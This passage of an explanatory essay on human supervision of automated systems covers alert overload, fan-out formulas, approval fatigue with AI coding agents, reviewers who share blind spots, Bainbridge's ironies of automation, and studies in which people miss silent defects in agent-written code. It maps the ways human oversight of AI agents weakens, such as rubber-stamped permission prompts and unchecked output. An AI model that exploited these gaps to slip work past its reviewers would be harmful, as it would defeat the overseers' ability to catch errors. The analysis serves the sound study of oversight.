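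Cameras that track the driver's eyes are a better check, but they also measure only part of attention. Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads, uses such a camera. In January 2025 NHTSA stepped up an investigation of the system after two fatal crashes in which cars using it struck stationary vehicles on motorways at night. A camera can detect that a driver is looking at a phone, but not whether a driver who faces the road has noticed the stopped car ahead. Sarter and Woods's pilots showed that people can look at something without noticing it.

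### Alerts in cyber defence

People who defend computer networks face different demands, because their alerts are frequent and mostly false. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, or one every 19 seconds. The teams could not deal with 67 per cent of them, and reported that 83 per cent were false. On those figures, about 760 alerts a day would be real, and a team that skipped alerts at random would miss around 510 of them. Vectra AI sells products that sort alerts, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers, but Conklin and colleagues also cite hospital studies that found a similar problem. In those studies, between 85 and 99.4 per cent of clinical alarms were invalid, and nurses in intensive care faced up to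 350 alarms per bed per day.

One example is a submarine technician who would monitor a network of nearly a thousand devices while also helping to track nearby vessels. A warning about hostile software may appear in the same list as a notice about outdated printer firmware. Some alerts need repairs that the crew cannot make at sea, and others never go away because of how the system was installed. The technician learns which types are almost always harmless and closes those alerts without reading them.

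Counting the alerts a person receives does not measure how much effort that person has left. Laboratory systems can estimate mental load with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but they need body sensors and eye tracking, which are impractical on a submarine. Conklin and colleagues propose inferring load from what the vessel is doing. More than 15 vessels nearby, or three or more manoeuvres in the past hour, would count as high load, and the software would then hold back minor alerts. It would estimate the risk of an attack separately, because a busy crew with no outside connection is less exposed than an idle one exchanging messages with the shore. The researchers present this as a hypothesis and have not yet measured whether such signals predict how well people review alerts.

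AI may reduce the number of false alerts, but it gives the analyst a page of machine-written reasoning to check instead of a one-line warning. If each of the 58 flags in the earlier example took five minutes to read, a reviewer would need nearly five hours to find eight faults. Approval requests from AI agents create the same burden, with added pressure when the agent is waiting for an answer.

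## How many systems one person can supervise, and whether a second person helps

A reliable machine leaves its supervisor idle for much of a shift, so employers have an obvious reason to give that person more machines to supervise. Fan-out is the number of automated systems that one person can supervise effectively. The usual way to estimate it comes from research on robot teams in the early 2000s, notably by Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich. It requires two measurements. Neglect time is how long a system runs acceptably after the supervisor turns away from it. Interaction time is how long the supervisor then needs to get it running acceptably again.

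Suppose that a delivery robot runs for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help. While it runs, its operator can give 30 seconds to each of nine other robots before returning to the first:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 270 / 30 + 1 = 10

### What waiting does to the estimate

Ten robots would keep the operator busy all the time, and the schedule works only if each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one, but real requests come irregularly. If the running and helping times vary randomly around the same averages (exponentially, in the standard queueing model), a robot in a group of ten waits about a minute on average for the operator, twice as long as the help takes. In a group of five, the average wait is about 16 seconds, but the operator is busy slightly less than half the time, which a manager may see as a reason to add more robots.

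Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, put waiting into the formula by adding it to the divisor. With 30 seconds of waiting in each cycle, the answer falls by almost half:

270 / (30 + 30) + 1 = 5.5

They counted several kinds of waiting. A vehicle may wait while the operator works out what it is doing, while the operator deals with other vehicles, or because the operator hasn't realised it needs help. In their simulation of identical, independent drones, including these waits reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, and most of the delay came from operators not noticing that a drone needed them. Highly automated drones that acted unless the operator objected should have shortened the queues, but even with these, capacity was 36 per cent lower than the simple formula predicted. A display that doesn't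 show which machine needs help therefore limits how many machines a person can supervise.

The larger divisor fits some of these waits better than others. An operator who is working out what one drone is doing cannot help another, so that time belongs with interaction time. But a drone waiting in a queue takes none of the operator's time, and the effect of the delay depends on what happens during it. A parked delivery robot is only late, while a car stopped in a junction blocks everyone behind it. The car's supervisor can therefore look after fewer cars than the formula gives, even if each one needs only a few seconds of help.

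### When every machine asks at once

Both versions of the formula assume that machines need help independently of one another. But vehicles that run the same software share a competence boundary, so an event that pushes one past it may push them all past it at once.

Suppose that five people look after 100 vehicles, each of which needs 30 seconds of help per hour. This comes to 50 minutes of work an hour, or ten minutes for each person, and the team appears to have plenty of time to spare. If all 100 vehicles ask at once, clearing the queue takes ten minutes:

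100 × 30 / 5 = 600 seconds

The average vehicle waits nearly five minutes for 30 seconds of help. To answer every vehicle within 30 seconds, the company would need 50 people on duty to do work that one person could normally do in an hour. If the cause persists, the first vehicles helped may need help again before the last ones are reached, and then the queue never clears.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in San Francisco, had a similar problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that this is correct. Waymo reported a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the requests had come so close together that a backlog formed. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an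 answer. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

Waymo's account fits the mechanism in the example but gives no figures for staff, requests or waiting times, so it cannot confirm the size of the effect. It also indicates that most of the cars could handle a dark signal, so the problem was not simply that they had reached the limit of their ability. A confirmation check that causes little delay when one car in a hundred requests it can stop traffic when all of them do. Waymo said it had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment and was adapting them to a larger fleet.

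### Why longer runs do not free the supervisor

AI agents that write software can now work for long periods without help. According to the formula, ten times the neglect time should allow roughly ten times the fan-out if interaction time stays the same. But an agent that works longer also produces more for somebody to check, which increases interaction time.

Suppose that a developer spends five minutes instructing an agent and then 15 minutes reviewing each hour of its work. With runs of one hour, the fan-out is 4:

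60 / (5 + 15) + 1 = 4

With runs of ten hours, it is only about 4.9:

600 / (5 + 150) + 1 ≈ 4.9

Fan-out cannot exceed 5, however long the runs are. The developer can supervise more agents only by reviewing less of what each one does. If the review takes three minutes per hour of work instead of 15, fan-out with one-hour runs is 8.5.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed figures on its own staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, call human attention the bottleneck for what the agents produce. By August 2026, interactive agents were running for six hours for every hour employees worked. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that the company assumed a 40-hour week for each person and added up the running time of agents and of the further agents they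 started. Because the ratio measures running time, it is not a fan-out of six, and it doesn't show whether anybody supervised the agents well.

The same study estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the results by department. Marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours, legal and policy staff 26, and finance staff 43. Engineers and researchers would need 424 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who read agent output for ten hours a week would get through about 2 per cent of it. The engineer has to know which parts of the rest are worth reading, though much of it probably is not.

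The agents give little help with that choice. One engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed when they want a juice box opened as when they have cut a finger. Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about incidents in complex systems, connects this with a 2004 paper by Gary Klein, David Woods and others, which argued that a machine needs some model of what people are doing before it can coordinate with them. Marking urgent requests can greatly shorten the wait for them. If five of the 100 vehicles in the earlier example were in danger and their requests were marked as urgent, the five operators could answer all of them immediately. Without the marking, those vehicles would wait nearly five minutes on average, like the rest.

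Another of Anthropic's figures is harder to use because reports differ on what it measures. Diario TI reports that agents spent about 80 per cent of the time in interactive sessions waiting for new instructions, whereas Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes the 80 per cent as a share of delays. On either reading, an agent can be idle without the person supervising it being overloaded. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, points out that measuring agents by clock time counts a person who has gone home for the night as a bottleneck.

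### What developers do while agents work

Two studies from 2026 examined this kind of supervision directly. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to diagram how they supervise. The researchers started from Sheridan's cycle of planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning, and changed it where the diagrams differed from it.

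Instructing mostly disappeared as a separate first step, because the agent can act on a plan in ordinary language. Developers sometimes monitored the agent as it ran, but they treated inspecting its finished work as a separate activity. Many also described a stage that the researchers call "Wait", in which they left the agent alone. Some used this time to plan and start another task with another agent, as the fan-out formula assumes. One participant did other work or watched YouTube. After inspecting the work, developers either told the agent what to correct or corrected it themselves. Learning often meant updating a file of standing instructions for the agent to use next time.

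Park and colleagues then looked for the same activities in 102 Reddit discussion threads. In the first 30 threads they marked 1,114 relevant passages; 366 concerned review and only 73 concerned monitoring during a run. They had chosen the threads with the most talk about supervision, so these counts show what developers discuss rather than how they spend their time.

Interviews suggest that live monitoring is uncommon, at least for short tasks. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Most never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning as it ran. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent mid-run also worked badly, and one participant had to stop, rewrite the instructions and start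 again.

These developers did much of their work before the agent started. They limited what it could delete, drafted plans with it and broke large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. Small pieces are easier to review but shorten neglect time, since the agent soon needs its next assignment. Some of the Reddit users in Park's study instead wrote plans so thorough that they said agents could run for days while they managed other agents. The difference may reflect a year of progress in the agents, or the kind of developer who posts about successes.

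Review still took a lot of time. Developers found that code they had not written took longer to understand, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Some felt they had to reread everything after an agent fixed a fault, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. A task that takes three rounds of correction can therefore need nearly four full reviews, which makes the estimate of 15 minutes per hour of work look too low.

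### The shortcuts

Most participants in the interviews used shortcuts, which Dhanorkar and colleagues regard as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. One developer still read and approved every line, because colleagues would ask exactly how the code worked before they built on it. A shortcut affects fan-out by reducing the minutes of review per hour of work, but whether it is a good one depends on what the reviewer misses by using it.

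Some developers checked the plan and assumed the agent had followed it. This saves a great deal of reading, but the agent may depart from the plan. Developers on Reddit described checking specifically for work the agent had added without being asked.

Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Tests are better evidence than a plan because they run the code instead of describing it. They are weaker evidence when the same agent wrote both the code and the tests, since it can build the same misunderstanding of the requirement into both. One participant argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people guaranteed that the specification and the tests captured what the product manager or designer wanted. Reviewers would then have to check the tests instead, where an omission is at least as hard to see.

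Developers also commonly skimmed lists of functions, summaries of changes or diagrams that the agent drew on request. Skimming can reveal a function that doesn't belong, but it is much less likely to reveal one that is missing.

The riskiest habit was to trust the agent more when working with unfamiliar languages or libraries. One participant shipped a feature in the programming language Go, which they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another admitted having to trust the model about unfamiliar libraries. Calibrated reliance would mean trusting the agent less in such cases, because a reviewer who does not know the language is the least able to recognise a mistake in it. A third participant gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when their reports agreed.

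### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. The supervisor can then prevent harm instead of discovering it later, but each request interrupts both the supervisor and the agent. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading such requests closely after approving many harmless ones. Neely traces the term to a paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi. Neely also quotes the management scholar Marek Kowalkiewicz, who uses twenty as an illustrative number of requests after which "you just approve".

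In March 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in *Claude Code Auto Mode* that users of the company's coding agent approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. They gave this as evidence of inattentive review, but careful reviewers would also approve most requests if most were sound. If 95 of every 100 requests are sound, a perfect reviewer will approve 95 per cent of them. The approval rate alone therefore doesn't show whether users are reviewing requests carefully.

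The volume of requests still makes inattention likely. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If a prompt appeared every three minutes, a user would see 400 a week and, at the published refusal rate, refuse 28. Reading all 400 properly, at 20 seconds each, would take more than two hours. A user may reasonably become more reluctant to refuse when bad requests are rare, as signal detection theory predicts, but one who has stopped reading will miss even the obvious ones.

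Experienced users often turn approval prompts off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers a February 2026 Anthropic study in which the share of sessions with every action approved automatically rose from about 20 per cent among new users to more than 40 per cent among experienced ones. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of work steps, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The figures suggest that some people stop approving actions in advance and instead intervene when something looks wrong. They do not show that these people intervene in the right cases, and users who stay long enough to become experienced may have differed from the others from the start.

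### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

If one person cannot check everything, an organisation can ask a second person to check it too. Suppose that each of two reviewers misses 30 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, they both miss only 9 per cent:

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

Now suppose that 20 faults in every 100 are invisible to both reviewers, perhaps because the screen they share omits the relevant information. Each reviewer still misses 30 in total, so each misses ten of the 80 visible faults, or one in eight. Together they miss all 20 invisible faults and about one of the others:

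20 + 80 × (1/8) × (1/8) ≈ 21

| Number of reviewers | Faults missed by all, if misses are independent | Faults missed by all, if 20% are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 3% | 20% |

A third reviewer is almost useless in the second case. The reviewers' individual scores are the same in both cases, so a manager cannot use them to tell which case applies. Dividing the work may also be better than duplicating it. If halving each person's load reduced their miss rate from 30 per cent to below 21 per cent, two people who each checked half the items would catch more than two who both checked everything.

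The developer who compared two agents faced the same uncertainty. Agreement between the agents is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes, and models trained on similar data may make the same ones.

### Crews and single pilots

For decades, airliners have carried two pilots who check each other. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (2000) tested whether a second person reduces automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. On a simulated flight task, students in crews of two were no better at avoiding either kind of error than students who worked alone.

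Because students might lack the discipline of a professional crew, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) tested airline crews in a simulator in *Aircrews and Automation Bias*. The bias persisted there as well. Neither training about automation bias nor display prompts to verify the automation's information made a difference. After the automation falsely reported an engine fire, some participants remembered other signs of a fire that the simulator had never shown, as in earlier work with single pilots, so a crew's discussion may rely on evidence that does not exist.

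The comparison between professional crews and single pilots is weaker evidence than the student study because it relied on data from an earlier experiment, while the student study tested crews and individuals in the same experiment. But the two results agree, and a plausible reason is that two pilots see the same displays and have had the same training, so a misleading display can mislead both. None of the three pilots in the cockpit of Asiana Flight 214 noticed that the autothrottle had stopped controlling their speed.

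Extra people help more clearly when they do different work. Qantas Flight 32 happened to have five pilots aboard, so some could work through the alerts while others flew the aircraft and thought about the landing. The benefit came from having more time and attention, and did not depend on one pilot catching another's mistakes.

### Leaving it to somebody else

A second person can also reduce the effort of the first. In the classic experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), students talking over an intercom heard what seemed to be another participant having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear it, 85 per cent went for help before it ended. The share fell to 62 per cent among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31 per cent among those who thought four were. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

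A reviewer checking a machine has an assigned duty, unlike a bystander deciding whether to help a stranger. *Lean Back or Lean In?*, by Dietlind Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch (2023), reports an experiment closer to supervision, in which 42 people looked for faults in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards on which a robot had already marked the faults it found. Late in the task, the robot missed some faults. People working with the robot found 3.3 of these on average, compared with 4.2 for people working alone.

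The two groups searched about as much of each board, took about as long and reported similar effort, but the researchers suggest that those who followed the robot looked at the boards with less attention. The result comes from one small study, but it casts doubt on using records of how long a second reviewer spent on a file, or how far down the page they scrolled, as evidence of attention.

### Handing over between shifts

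When a system runs day and night, supervisors work in shifts, and each has to learn the system's state from the one before. On 6 July 1988, the day shift on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and fitted a temporary cover. The night shift did not know this, and when the other pump failed, they started the first one. Gas escaped and exploded. The disaster killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that the failure to pass on this information was part of the cause.

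Hospitals provide better evidence that handovers can improve. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer and colleagues, 2014) covers nine hospitals that trained junior doctors to hand over patients in a fixed format, with the incoming doctor repeating back the main points. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100. The study had no comparison group over the same period, so other changes may account for some of the improvement.

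A handover also brings in someone who has not yet formed a view. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve was closed because a lamp on the panel had gone out, but the lamp showed only that the command to close had gone through. A supervisor arriving for the next shift suspected a leak and had a backup valve closed. He needed the plant's readings from the people he was relieving, but if they had also convinced him of their explanation, he might not have questioned the lamp.

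## How the three hazards combine

A supervisor often meets brittleness, poor transparency and heavy workload in the same few minutes. The machine reaches a situation it cannot handle, and somebody who has been watching it must work out what it was doing while alarms sound. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper about industrial plants, explained why better automation can make those minutes harder. The argument has five premises:

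1. Designers leave people the tasks that they cannot work out how to automate.
2. These tasks are mostly rare and difficult, since many of them arise only when something has gone wrong.
3. The skill and up-to-date knowledge that such tasks require come from doing the work, which the machine now does.
4. People cannot watch a process attentively for long when very little happens.
5. Companies often choose a machine because it decides better or faster than a person, and a person cannot then check its decisions in real time.

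Together, these premises imply that automation gives supervisors a job that only someone already controlling the process could do well. Because the automation is brittle, it leaves them the rare, difficult cases it can't handle. Their monitoring workload consists of a long, quiet watch followed by a rush of work. Because the system lacks transparency, they have trouble checking its decisions and know too little when they have to take over.

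Bainbridge illustrated the loss of skill with process operators who had to move a plant from one steady level to another. Experienced operators did this smoothly with a few actions, while beginners made the plant swing above and below the target. Fine timing fades without use, so an expert who has spent months watching may perform like a beginner. The expert also has trouble interpreting the results, because a strange reading may come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction.

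Knowledge of the plant's current state takes time to build up. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who responds to an alarm has to act before building up this knowledge.

Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it can correct no further, as the autopilot did on the China Airlines 747. For this reason Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" and thought graceful degradation a poor goal for them. A fault hidden this way leaves the supervisor less time to respond. Gradual failure is still an advantage when people can see it, as with the soggy flower bed described earlier, which warned its owner over several weeks.

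Two of the premises are too strong. First, Bainbridge put the limit of effective watching at about half an hour, but Mackworth's participants detected only about 10 per cent fewer signals after that time. Second, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Somebody who could never plan the shortest route for a delivery van can still see that a route misses an address. Bainbridge allowed for this by suggesting that people can judge whether a decision is broadly acceptable. Checking is hardest where a company automated a decision because human judgement was inadequate for it, since the supervisor has only that same judgement to check it with. The argument survives both corrections because it requires only that supervisors be slower and less accurate than hands-on operators.

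### Delays that add up

Suppose that a stuck valve will make a chemical tank overflow in ten minutes, and that each step of the response takes the following time:

| Step | Operator controlling by hand, minutes | Supervisor of an automatic controller, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | 1 | 3 |
| Working out the cause | 3 | 6 |
| Correcting it | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 13 |

The operator finishes with four minutes to spare, but the supervisor finishes three minutes too late. If a better alarm let the supervisor notice the problem within one minute, the supervisor's total would fall to 11 minutes, and the tank would still overflow. If a better display also cut the time for diagnosis to three minutes, the total would fall to eight, which is just fast enough. But if the controller had masked the rising level for the first four minutes, only six would remain once the problem became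 visible, and a supervisor who needed eight would still be too late to prevent the overflow.

A remedy for one hazard can therefore look useless in a trial because the other two still use up the time available to respond. If a plant allows plenty of time, a supervisor can be slow without causing harm, which is one reason the same degree of automation may be safe in a warehouse and dangerous in an aircraft.

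### Harder recovery and net harm

Bainbridge's argument concerns how well people recover once something has gone wrong. It does not establish that automation does more harm than good. Suppose that a plant run by hand has 100 hazardous events a year, of which 5 per cent end badly. Automation prevents 90 of them, but supervisors are so out of practice that 25 per cent of the remaining ten end badly:

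100 × 0.05 = 5

10 × 0.25 = 2.5

The automated plant does half as much harm as the manual one, even though each event that still occurs is five times as likely to end badly. The two plants would do equal harm if recovery failed half the time.

The calculation also has to include events that the automation causes. If it prevents 90 events but creates 15 new ones, 25 remain, and at the same failure rate about six end badly, which is more than before. The outcome depends on the number of events as much as on the supervisor's skill, but a change in that number is hard to see because accident investigators study events that occurred. In the first case, they would find that supervisors failed five times as often as the old operators, but they would have no record of the 90 events that the automation prevented.

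### Out of the loop

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) tested the claim that watching an automated system makes people slower to take over from it. Participants faced a series of navigation decisions with varying levels of help from an expert system. Some made every decision themselves, some had the system make every decision, and others used a version that gave advice, acted with their approval, or acted unless they objected. The system then failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

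After the failure, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked by hand. Partial control slowed people less. Full automation did not reduce the workload that people reported. When asked about the situation, the fully automated group had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it. If they are right, a display that only shows the supervisor more facts will not remove the problem.

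That was one task in one laboratory. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and is positive if a measure tends to rise with the degree of automation. The averages fitted a trade-off:

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
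|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. No middle degree of automation clearly gave the benefits without worsening performance after a breakdown. The trade-off looked steepest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that covered this change, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with normal performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. A designer who worries about breakdowns therefore has some reason to leave at least part of the choice to a person. But the −0.90 seems to rest on only two of the six experiments, because the others did not measure performance after a breakdown.

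Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked conditions by whether the differences between them were statistically significant. The averages therefore show the direction of the trade-off and how consistently it appears, but not how much worse people become, which is needed to calculate net harm.

They also do not settle whether the effect applies to today's general-purpose AI. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) calls this an open question, since generative AI gathers information, analyses it, decides and acts all at once, for nearly a billion users. Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, although the commentary attributes the classical findings only to trained operators. But the students had practised a narrow task with a clear right answer, which is very different from asking a chatbot for legal advice.

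### The dispute over real control rooms

Findings from simple tasks and student participants may not apply to professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the lumberjack effect in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures, either manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack effect would have lowered it. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled failures.

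Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment could not refute them. Their most important objection is that the automation never failed. A valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close, but the procedure system supporting the crew kept working. A working aid should help people deal with a faulty valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid stops or gives wrong instructions.

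They also questioned the measure of situation awareness, which assessed whether operators knew how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not reveal a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation, though Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.

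The last objection is that each condition had only eight crews. If the same eight crews work under both conditions, a standard test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only when the average difference between conditions is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of that difference across crews. The experiment would usually miss moderate effects, so finding no effect on failures is weak evidence that none exists. The small sample does not explain the rise in situation awareness, which the experiment did detect.

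Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. Their reasons go beyond one experiment. They had already argued, in the earlier exchange with Kaber, that complex technological systems differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree. On that view, researchers cannot predict what will happen in a control room by extrapolating from a laboratory task, and should learn by observing complex work.

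The two sides are partly arguing about different events. A supervisor has to cope with faults in the plant and faults in the automation. The nuclear experiment is useful evidence about plant faults, which professional crews did not handle detectably worse with more automation. It provides little evidence about cases where the automation itself misleads them. The lumberjack effect remains plausible there, but its size among professionals is unknown.

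### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed while the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night. The autopilot needs consistent speed readings, so it disconnected, and the automatic thrust control disconnected soon after. The flight controls also switched to a reserve mode in which the computers no longer prevented a stall.

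The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. The one at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet and lost speed. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover. The crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, although usable speed readings had returned after about a minute.

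The automation reached the limit of its competence abruptly, flying normally until the speed readings disagreed and then handing full control to the pilots. Its failure was obvious, as Bainbridge had recommended, but the autopilot alarm did not reveal the cause. The computers had detected the disagreement but displayed no clear message about it, so the pilots had to infer it from a series of alerts about its consequences.

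The stall warning then made things worse. Its computer treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which happened because the stall was so deep. The warning therefore stopped when the stall was at its worst, and could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. A crew that took silence as a good sign would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

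Neither co-pilot had trained in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there. Automation normally flew the high-altitude part of every trip, so they got no practice on the job either. Bainbridge suggested that a well-practised manual response can "buy time" in such cases. Here the response was to hold a known nose angle and engine thrust until the airspeed readings returned, but it could not help pilots who had not identified the problem.

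The accident fits Bainbridge's premises closely, but one accident cannot show how often the conditions she described lead to disaster. The BEA also examined earlier flights that had lost airspeed readings to icing at altitude, and those crews kept control. The same type of autopilot had also flown many uneventful hours, which any estimate of net harm should include.

### When the machine raises no alarm

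On Flight 447 the automation at least signaled that it had stopped working. People do worse when automation has failed but still appears to be working. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared students who had a very reliable but imperfect aid with students who had none. Those with the aid missed events when it failed to prompt them. Some also followed its wrong recommendations even though other instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

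AI coding agents create similar conditions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it contained a fault that made a set of automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two it contained a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

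Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. They rated their confidence after each task, and gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79 per cent). Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager would have learned almost nothing about which work was faulty by asking these programmers how sure they were.

In 65 of the 71 cases where a participant missed the defect, the participant had done some checking beyond the compulsory test, but much of it could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would probably not have revealed this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have, because the code would have returned a nonzero balance instead of zero.

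Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, recognised it in 30 of those, and corrected it in 26. Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. Most failures therefore came before participants had any evidence to interpret, when they had to decide what might be wrong. Bainbridge saw the same difficulty in plant supervision. Choosing a good test requires an understanding of the task, which the programmer has less reason to develop if the agent has done the work. Participants who rated themselves as advanced in the programming language resolved 57 per cent of the silent defects, against 17 per cent for beginners, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

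A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, since the second result comes from only six people and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty.

Another reason for caution is that participants resolved about 39 per cent of silent defects that came before the visible failure. If a warning raises attention and then wears off, detection should fall back to roughly that level, and 1 in 11 is far below it. Perhaps a correct result after a failure reassures people too much, but with so few participants, an unlucky mix of people and tasks is at least as likely an explanation.

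The experiment also had no group that reviewed code written by a person, so it cannot show how many of the misses came from trusting a machine. Some defects may have been hard to find, as participants resolved 75 per cent of them in the billing task and only 8 per cent in another. The conditions were easier than ordinary work in that a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, which is more than most developers would expect. But the stakes were low, and one participant said this gave little reason to check carefully.

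### Does watching erode skill?

The programmers in that experiment could not have lost much skill in a single session. Bainbridge was concerned with years of supervision, and she expected the problem to grow with each generation. The automated plants of 1983 relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, but their successors would never have done so. Some operators evidently felt the loss. At one automated plant she knew of, night operators took manual control unless managers were there.

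The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies that nineteen experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those they performed without it in the three months after.

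Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, when they worked without it, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The difference of six percentage points would matter to patients and is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that regular use of the AI had made doctors less effective without it.

The study compares two periods, so it cannot establish that the software was the cause. Replies to it have focused on what else changed between the periods. The centres carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients may also have differed. The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3 per cent, lower than the rate without AI in the first. If the only change had been a loss of unaided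 skill, one would expect examinations with AI to do at least as well as the earlier ones without it, so the lower rate suggests that workload, patients or something else also changed.

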